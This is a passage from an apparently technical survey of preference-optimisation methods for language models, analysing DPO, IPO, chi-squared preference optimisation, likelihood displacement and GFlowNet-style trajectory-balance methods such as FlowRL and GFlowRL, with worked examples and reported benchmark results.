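$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta h)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right].$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which scales the update, is ½ at the start, approaches 1 if the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and shrinks as the margin in favour of the preferred response grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

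### Why pairs can be stored and reused

The Bradley–Terry equation relates the probability that one response is preferred to another to the rewards of the two responses. Whether this relationship holds doesn't depend on who wrote the responses or how the policy changes during training. DPO therefore needs no importance ratios, and it can train on the same pairs many times or on pairs written by people or other models.

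The source of the responses still matters because it determines which comparisons the dataset contains. In the standard recipe, both responses come from the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from a model that isn't available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. This only partly reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

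### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends on the policy only through $h$, so it constrains the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not their size. Suppose the dataset contains one pair from the running example, with B preferred to D, and β = 0.1. At the start, $h=0$ and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the probability of B then halves from 0.09 to 0.045 and that of D falls tenfold from 0.40 to 0.04, $h$ rises to $\log 5\approx1.61$ and the loss drops to 0.616. The other answers gain a total of 0.405 in probability, and the loss does not depend on how this is divided among them.

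| Policy | A | B | C | D | Wrong answers outside the data | Share correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Freed probability goes to A | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 | about 0 | 0.96 | 0.616 |
| Freed probability goes to new wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.555 | 0.616 |
| B rises instead | 0.562 | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.201 | about 0 | 0.80 | 0.616 |

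The last three policies are equally good by the loss, but one of them is worse than the model that training started from.

Enough comparisons would determine the whole distribution. If A, B, C and D were the only possible answers, three independent comparisons, each labelled many times, would fix three ratios between their probabilities. Since the four probabilities must sum to one, only the tilted distribution would fit. In that sense, DPO does target the tilted distribution. But real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, out of a vast number of possible responses, so the rest of the distribution depends on how the network generalises.

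*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three actions. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the probability each and $y_3$ none, and the only preference pair has $y_1$ as the winner and $y_2$ as the loser. If the policy gives these two actions probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b=0$. A policy that gives $y_1$ probability 0.1 and $y_3$ probability 0.9 therefore minimises the DPO loss. PPO with a KL penalty cannot converge to this policy, because any probability on $y_3$ makes the penalty infinite.

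The penalty would be finite for a real language model, which gives every response at least a little probability. The argument still holds, because the DPO loss does not depend on $y_3$, whatever its reference probability, and the penalty for moving 90% of the probability to a very unlikely response would still be large.

Training may not reach a bad minimum even if one exists. Xu and colleagues, who also compare DPO and PPO on dialogue and code, tested whether it does using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. One response was missing from the data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO gave them low probability because it generates its own responses and the KL penalty applies to them.

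*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a loss derived from a KL penalty gives so little protection. The KL divergence is a sum over responses of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A single term is negative when $t$ is below 1 and lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37. The full sum can't be negative, because the probability that some responses lose must go to others.

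Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this objective, lowering the probability of those responses earns a bonus, because the probability can move to responses that carry no penalty. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, every optimum of this objective cuts each response in the data, preferred or rejected, to at most 37% of its reference probability. Both objectives lead to the same loss, so we cannot tell from a low loss which one the policy has solved.

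### Likelihood displacement

The last row of the table shows what would happen if the policy kept an independent score for each answer. A DPO step would raise B's score and lower D's by the same amount, so B's probability could only go up. In a neural network, the responses share parameters, and the preferred response often becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the average log-probability of the preferred responses ends lower than it began. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

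They found both kinds even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

A toy version shows how "Yes" can gain from a comparison between "No" and "Never". Suppose the model's internal state is a single number and each token's score is that state times a fixed number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", the update moves the state in the direction −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. A step of that size changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.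 Real models use long vectors, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues has the same structure. When the two responses are alike, what they share cancels out of the update, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the preferred response good.

For longer responses, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the model's internal states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each set with a different range of scores. The higher the score, the further the probability of the preferred responses fell, and at low scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the fall.

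One experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, but both ended up refusing less often. Each model wrote two responses per prompt and was then trained to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most comparisons were between two similar texts.

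The contrast between the two responses in a pair affected displacement more than who wrote them. Displacement occurred here even though each model wrote its own pairs, while DPO caused none on pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people. Keeping only the 5% of self-written pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also solved the problem.

Later work has examined where DPO moves probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down unlikely responses concentrates probability on the tokens the model already found most likely. The resulting text may not even be grammatical. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO update can shift probability to responses that nobody preferred, especially those that were already likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the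 preferred and rejected responses declined steadily, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both probabilities can fall in a model with 410 million parameters.

Some decline in the preferred responses' log-probability is expected, though, if the reference model has already learned to produce them. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts the argument. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If the preferred responses are typical of that model, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability, even if it improves the policy. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved many models in general use, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

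*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found that DPO degraded mathematical reasoning. It links this to displacement, because few responses to a maths problem are correct and any probability lost by a correct response is likely to shift to an incorrect one.

### Pairs with only one possible winner

Another problem is that most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so the preferred response wins every time in the data. The Bradley–Terry model can only give a win probability of 1 if the reward gap is infinite, so $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows and has no minimum. Changing β doesn't help, because it only affects how fast the margin grows.

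If annotators split 80 to 20 on a pair, the best fit has $\beta h=\log 4$, so the margin $h$ stops growing at 13.9 if β = 0.1 and at 1.39 if β = 1. In this case, β does control how far the policy moves. But even with a true split of 80 to 20, three labels would all favour the response that most annotators prefer about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this weakness. They argue that a separate reward model gives some accidental protection against it. Developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

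Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a response's win rate, the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn at random from the model that wrote the pairs. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so its tilted distribution never has to be infinitely lopsided. Much the same algebra as for DPO then gives a squared loss with a fixed target for the margin:

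$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

With β = 0.1, the target is $h=5$, so training would raise the ratio of B to D by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. A larger margin would increase the loss.

With two actions, an even reference policy and a preference that always goes the same way, IPO's optimal policy chooses the preferred action 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's chooses it 100% of the time at every β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three actions. At every β they tried, DPO drove an action's probability to 1 if it won all its comparisons and to 0 if it never won. IPO stayed near the reference policy when β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

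*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO pushes every pair to the same margin, which exaggerates weak preferences and holds back strong ones. This is true when each pair has a single label. When pairs are labelled repeatedly, IPO's target depends on how much the labels agree, so an 80–20 split lowers it from 5 to 3.

IPO also does not control where the freed probability goes, because its loss depends on the same $h$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this point, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that if the data never include one of three actions, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

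### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change the penalty instead. They argue that KL divergence penalises a policy too weakly for favouring responses that the reference model rarely produces, for which the data contain little information about the reward. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as 1,000 in this average but about 7 in the KL divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio.

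χPO changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ for each probability ratio $z$. It also clips the resulting margin. The logarithm is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can make a response's optimal probability exactly zero, and the reward then can't be expressed in terms of the policy.

For rewards between 0 and $R$, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty and roughly $1+R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

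In the earlier example of over-optimisation, where a faulty reward model overrated the rare wrong answer E, replacing the KL penalty with the mixed one at β = 0.1 raises the target's share of correct answers from 29% to about 95%. Part of this difference arises because the mixed penalty is stricter at the same β. When β is tuned separately for each penalty, the share still peaks higher with the mixed penalty, at about 96% compared with 90% for the KL penalty.

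Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, a stronger guarantee than DPO has. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that implicit rewards stay within a known range.

χPO reduces over-optimisation, but it only partly addresses displacement. Its loss still involves just the two responses in the pair. In the example where B halves and D falls tenfold, it drops from 0.693 to about 0.60. Pipano and colleagues' analysis gives the same verdict. A penalty resists displacement, by their criterion, if its term for a single response is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. For KL the minimum is at 0.37, and for χPO's mixed penalty it is at 0.57, which is better but still below 1.

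### Failures that come from the target

Two recent papers criticise DPO for behaviour that comes more from the tilted distribution than from the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still finds the rejected response more likely. For example, if the reference model strongly favours D, training can raise the probability of B relative to D without making B the more likely response. They conclude that DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning are equivalent only if the optimal policy ranks every preferred response above the rejected one, and they add constraints to the objective to enforce this.

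The behaviour is real, but the conclusion is too strong. The derivation of DPO uses only changes relative to the reference model and does not assume that $\pi^*$ ranks the preferred response first. At β = 1 in the running example, the tilted distribution gives B 12% and D 20%, and reinforcement learning with the same penalty would have the same target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite solution. Yang and colleagues also warn that the gradient weakens before the ranking flips. At β = 1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time B catches up with D, but at β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.46.

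Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when a reference model already matches human preferences on some prompts but does badly on others, DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses can't improve its responses to the second group without worsening its responses to the first. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, however good the reference model is on that prompt, and the loss falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The tilted distribution has the same defect, since it differs from the reference model wherever two responses have different rewards. The paper's EXPO losses penalise distance from the reference model directly and won more head-to-head comparisons than the DPO-type methods tested.

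### Repairs to the loss

The most common fix for displacement is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response. In the refusal experiment, the term stopped refusals from falling but increased them less than filtering the data did. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the term does not give χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, and for language models it is not. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that preferred responses mostly kept their probability during training with such a term, but it has no comparison run without the term.

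Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ as the penalty for each response. This is lowest at $t=1$, so it meets their criterion. In effect, it divides β by the response's probability ratio, which strengthens the regularisation as a preferred response becomes less likely. On summaries of Reddit posts, it reduced displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO. It doesn't fully prevent displacement, however. In the example where B halves, the loss still drops, to about 0.11.

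It helps to check what a paper counts as displacement. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward under DPO rose, then fell back to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means the preferred response was still more likely than under the reference model, so this is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The ACPO method kept the preferred reward higher, with nearly the same final margin of about 27.

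Keeping the preferred response likely does not necessarily produce a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple comparisons. This correction makes small gains hard to detect, so some variants may still help a little.

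## Flow-based methods that match a reward distribution

Unlike DPO, flow-based methods keep the partition function $Z$ in the loss and estimate it. This lets them learn from numerical rewards and from any number of responses to a prompt, from any source.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. If one molecule has a reward of 4 and another has a reward of 2, a trained network makes the first twice as often as the second. Unpenalised reinforcement learning would learn to make only the first. Proportional sampling suits problems such as drug discovery, where chemists want many good candidates to test.

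In *Flow of Reasoning*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compare generation to flowing water. A volume $Z$ enters at the start and divides at every junction, and the amount that reaches each finished object equals its reward. The policy at a junction is the share of the water that takes each exit. Since no water is lost, $Z$ is the sum of all the rewards, and an object with reward $R$ has probability $R/Z$.

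Training penalises imbalances in this flow. One condition, detailed balance, compares the flow at the two ends of a single step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that such local losses take many updates to carry information about a reward back to the early steps of a long sequence. *Trajectory balance* (2022) therefore imposes one condition on the whole path:

$$Z\prod_t P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=R\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t).$$

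$P_F$ is the policy, and $P_B$ is a backward policy that gives the probability of each earlier state given the later one. Generating molecules requires $P_B$ because the same molecule can be built in several orders. In text, each prefix has only one predecessor, so $P_B$ is 1 and drops out. With this objective, early steps get credit immediately, though gradients from long sequences can be noisier.

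### Trajectory balance for text

For a response $y$, the product of the forward probabilities is just $\pi(y)$, so the condition becomes $Z\,\pi(y)=R(y)$. Choosing $R(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ makes the solution the tilted distribution and makes $Z$ its partition function. Taking logarithms and squaring the error gives the trajectory balance loss:

$$\delta(y)=\log Z+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}=\delta(y)^2.$$

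The residual $\delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability and its target probability. In the running example with β = 0.2, $\log Z$ is 4.49. At the start of training, A has a residual of 4.49 − 5 = −0.51, so its probability is $e^{-0.51}$, or 60%, of its target. D has a residual of 4.49, so it is about 90 times too likely. The gradient of the loss is $2\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so a gradient descent step raises A's probability a little and lowers D's a lot.

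### Why the source of the responses can vary

A square can't be negative, so the average loss is zero only if the residual is zero for every response the sampler can produce. If the sampler can produce every response, the only solution is $\pi=\pi^*$, however often it produces each one. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) states the result in this form, and *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that the minimum is unique for a fixed backward policy. The responses can therefore come from an old copy of the policy or from another model.

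The loss also needs no importance ratios. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contrasts it with directly minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target, where each stored response must be weighted by the whole-response ratio $\pi/\mu$, which makes the estimates very noisy.

Training on a finite dataset may not find this minimum. Dall'Antonia and colleagues warn that training cannot correct errors in regions it never visits. If the data contain only A and B and $Z$ is adjustable, any policy that keeps their probabilities in the ratio 50 : 9 has zero loss, even one that gives most of its probability to D. If we knew the true $Z$, zero loss would require probabilities of 0.830 for A and 0.149 for B, and only the remaining 2% would be undetermined. The choice of sampler also matters when the network cannot represent the target exactly, because the residuals of responses that are sampled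 more often count for more in the loss.

### Estimating the partition function

$Z$ has too many terms to sum. One option is to train a parameter or a small network to predict it. Another is to notice that when the residual is zero, every response implies the same value of $\log Z$. We can average these values over the $K$ responses to a prompt:

$$\log\hat Z=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{r(y_i)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right).$$

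With this batch estimate of $\log Z$, the loss is the variance of the implied values across the batch. Yu and colleagues used it because a language model has trouble learning $\log Z$ accurately. The asynchronous system of Bartoldson and colleagues also uses a batch estimate.

For responses from the current policy, the average has expected value $J(\pi)/\beta$, the penalised objective divided by β. This is below $\log Z$ by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so strictly the average estimates $\log Z$ only once training has finished. In the example, it starts at 3.0 and rises towards 4.49 as the policy approaches the target.

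With two responses, the average lies halfway between the two implied values, so both residuals have the same size. The mean loss is then

$$\frac14\left(h-\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, as in DPO. Apart from the factor of ¼, this is the IPO loss with a reward gap of ½ for every pair. In the running example, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 1, so the target for $h$ is 5. Like IPO, the two-response version leaves open where any freed probability goes. With $K$ responses to a prompt, the loss fixes $K-1$ ratios.

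In *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) identify a similar loss in the training of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. It replaces the reference model with the policy that generated the responses and uses the mean reward to estimate $\beta\log Z$. The two estimates agree while the current policy is close to the generating one. Because the generating policy keeps changing, so does the target.

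### The match with KL-penalised reinforcement learning

Now suppose the responses come from the current policy. Holding the sampling distribution fixed while differentiating, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\delta(y)^2\right]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=2\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\nabla J(\pi).$$

The last step uses the identity $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Gradient descent on the trajectory balance loss is therefore, on average, gradient ascent on the KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective. $\log Z$ acts as REINFORCE's baseline, so its value affects only the gradient's variance. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) also concludes that, when the backward policy is fixed, the two methods differ on-policy only in how they reduce variance.

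The sampling distribution has to stay fixed in this calculation. Dall'Antonia and colleagues point out that if training also differentiated through the sampler, the policy could lower its loss by no longer generating the responses with large errors, without correcting those errors.

When responses are sampled from the current policy, "distribution matching" differs from "reward maximisation" only in having a KL penalty. The squared loss is a different method from KL-penalised reward maximisation only when the responses come from an older policy or another source. Flow-based training doesn't require such responses, and FlowRL and GFlowRL both sample from a recent copy of the policy, as PPO does.

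### Early experiments with language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) introduced GFlowNet fine-tuning for language models. The method treats a chain of reasoning as a hidden variable and trains the model to sample chains in proportion to how well they explain the answer. With 10 labelled examples, it made a 6-billion-parameter model 10.9 percentage points more accurate at classifying sentences as subjective or objective than supervised fine-tuning did. With 50 demonstrations of integer arithmetic, it beat both supervised fine-tuning and PPO by 63%.

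Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, applied the idea offline by training models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with a detailed balance loss on stored preference pairs. On a dialogue dataset, they measured diversity by the average distance between sentence embeddings, and GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the dataset's reference answers. GDPO scored 69.0 for diversity and won 43.7% of comparisons, while DPO scored 35.3 and won 51.8%. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.5, which flattens its token probabilities, increased its diversity only to 50.8 and reduced its win rate to 20.6%. GDPO's win rate has a standard error of 9 points, so the difference in quality is uncertain, and GDPO did worse on summarisation.

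Yu and colleagues applied trajectory balance to whole reasoning steps, mixing fresh responses with a buffer of high-reward ones. With as few as 15 training examples, their model found several solutions to puzzles such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 20 such puzzles in *Do GFlowNets Transfer?* and tested them on a version with 42 as the goal. In one setting, a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate in 20 attempts rose from 6% to 30% on the original game. Gains on the new game were small and inconsistent, with almost no increase in the number of distinct solutions.

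### FlowRL

These tasks had short answers. Zhu and colleagues wanted to use trajectory balance on reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens, where the log-probability of a response is a sum of thousands of terms and the gradients exploded. Their FlowRL loss divides the log-probabilities by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowRL}}=w\left(\log Z_\phi(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

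A three-layer network, $Z_\phi$, predicts the partition function from the model's internal states, averaged over the prompt. The reward $\hat r$ is standardised within a group of eight responses, the same way GRPO computes its advantage. The coefficient $1/\beta$ is 15. The weight $w$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, clipped to stay near 1.

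Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on maths and tested them on six benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 10.0% and 5.1%, meaning percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model had smaller gains of 3.2 points over GRPO and 3.7 over PPO.

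Most of FlowRL's average gain came from three benchmarks, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. On AMC 2023, a competition for school students, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. The GRPO baseline also looks weak in places. Training the larger model with GRPO lowered its Minerva score from 27.0% to 19.0%, so some of FlowRL's advantage on that benchmark comes from GRPO making the model worse.

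FlowRL also did best on code, with a different 7-billion-parameter model. It solved 37.4% of LiveCodeBench problems per attempt, compared with 35.1% for PPO and 32.8% for GRPO. It solved 56.3% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate the variety among 16 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Scores ranged from 1, if at least 14 attempts used essentially the same approach, to 5, if no approach appeared more than three times. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most varied of the baselines. But the score doesn't depend on whether attempts are correct, and even the larger FlowRL model solved fewer than a quarter of these problems per attempt, so most of the variety was among wrong answers.

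Removing the weight $w$ cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, a drop that is hard to explain. Zhu and colleagues justify the weight by saying that trajectory balance assumes responses sampled from the current policy, but these are needed only for its gradient to match the KL gradient. With the usual clipping range, $w$ would stay between 0.8 and 1.2, which seems too narrow to account for nine points.

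### GFlowRL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that FlowRL's weak part is the network that predicts $Z$. The policy starts from a well-trained model and needs only small changes, whereas this network starts from random weights and has a few hundred updates to learn a complicated function of the prompt. To test whether the network had learned anything, they replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 36.19% with the noise and 35.61% with the network.

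FlowRL was also severely unstable during training. The logs record a gradient size above a million in 55 of 421 steps, while the gradients of GRPO and GFlowRL never exceeded 6.2. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any oversized gradient to a fixed length, probably kept these steps from destroying the model.

GFlowRL replaces the network with the batch estimate. It still divides by length and uses an importance weight. It also clips the part of the residual that comes from the policy that generated the responses, so that a few outliers can't dominate an update.

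| Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL with noise for log Z | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

Replacing the network with noise lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3.7 points, which weakens the case that the network was useless. Liu and colleagues also report that the smaller model reached only 25.3% with a constant in place of $\log Z$. This is odd, because a constant should do at least as well as noise on nearly fresh responses, unless it was far from a sensible value.

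The batch estimate may not be the main reason for GFlowRL's lead either. Without the clipping of residuals, GFlowRL scored 37.0% on the smaller model, less than a point above FlowRL with noise. Clipping appears to add the other 3.9 points of the lead, though some of that may come from longer training, because the ablations ran for 100 steps and the full method peaked at 38.2% in another of them. The clipping rule also seems to work against its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave more room for raising the probability of neglected correct answers, but the printed formula applies the looser limit to responses that are already too likely.

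GFlowRL also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. FlowRL failed to converge on both. GFlowRL raised the 30-billion-parameter model's maths score from 74.5% to 78.3%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. It raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 steps, while GRPO reached 82.4% in 100, so the batch estimate does scale to larger models.

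A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on programming problems from Codeforces. DeepCoder, trained from the same starting model and data with an improved version of GRPO, reached 1936. Given 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, the GFlowRL model solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, and DeepCoder solved 2 that the GFlowRL model did not. In several of the examples Liu and colleagues print, DeepCoder was still reasoning and had produced no working program, so the gap may partly reflect how often each model finishes its answer.

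### What dividing by length does to the target

Both methods divide log-probabilities by length to keep training stable, but this also changes the target. Setting the FlowRL residual to zero for a response of $L$ tokens gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=L\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z\right).$$

If all responses have the same length, the term $L\log Z$ is the same for all of them, and the solution is

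$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{L}{\beta}\,r(y)\right).$$

The weight on the reward is therefore $L/\beta$, so FlowRL's coefficient of 15 becomes 15,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 120,000 for responses of 8,000. In the running example, with responses of 1,000 tokens, a reward gap of 1 would make D less likely relative to the correct answers by a factor of $e^{15000}$. The target is then practically the reference model restricted to correct answers, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to zero.

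Liu and colleagues also derive this multiplication by $L$, but they call the effect of length normalisation mild when responses have similar lengths. Although normalisation treats long and short responses almost equally in that case, it still makes the target thousands of times more sensitive to reward.

When lengths differ, $L\log Z$ no longer cancels, and the loss favours longer answers among the correct ones that become more likely. For example, if B is twice as long as A and C, training that multiplies the probabilities of A and C by $m$ must multiply B's by $m^2$. The probabilities sum to 1 when $m\approx1.54$, so B's share rises from 15% to 21% and A's falls to 77%.

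GFlowRL's test of its reward coefficient fits this analysis. Accuracy stayed between 37.2% and 38.2% for coefficients from 1 to 10. With responses of 1,000 tokens, coefficients of 1 and 10 correspond to weights of 1,000 and 10,000. At either weight, the target distribution gives wrong answers almost no probability.

### What explains the gains

The target is so sharp that the gains are unlikely to come from matching a softer distribution than GRPO's. The policy is also still far from the target after a few hundred updates, so the size and direction of each update matter more than the distribution it would eventually converge to.

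For fresh responses, FlowRL's update to a response is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{L}\left(15\,\hat r-\log Z_\phi-\frac1L\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\nabla\log\pi.$$

In a group where half the responses are correct, $15\,\hat r$ is +15 or −15. If a 1,000-token response has become 50 nats more likely than under the reference model, the last term in the brackets is 0.05. This leaves GRPO's standardised advantage divided by length, with a very weak KL penalty and an error from $\log Z_\phi$. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small beside 15, which may be why it did so little harm to the 7-billion-parameter model. A larger coefficient also makes errors in $\log Z_\phi$ relatively smaller, which may explain why FlowRL's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 35.6% as the coefficient went from 5 to 15.

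FlowRL differs from GRPO in how it handles responses from a slightly older version of the model. FlowRL clips only the weight $w$, so every token still contributes to the update, unlike with PPO-style clipping. This could preserve useful updates on unlikely tokens and therefore some diversity, but ordinary clipping affects few tokens at the small lags in these runs. Running GRPO with FlowRL's weighting and everything else unchanged would show how much this matters.

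Differences in the training recipe could also account for part of GFlowRL's lead. The GFlowRL paper's figures for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL on the Qwen2.5 models match those in the FlowRL paper. GFlowRL used 16 responses per prompt where FlowRL used 8, filtered groups by accuracy, penalised overlong answers and sampled differently at evaluation. On the mixture-of-experts models, for which Liu and colleagues list one set of training settings, its lead over GRPO was 2.5 points and 1.0 point, compared with 8.4 and 12.1 on the two Qwen2.5 models. However, the mixture-of-experts models had much higher starting scores, so they had less room to improve.

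GFlowRL's answers were also more varied on the AIME diversity test, scoring 3.93 against 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. The gap is large compared with the judge's inconsistency. But FlowRL and GFlowRL share nearly the same sharp target, so the target can't explain the difference between them.

### Trading reward for entropy

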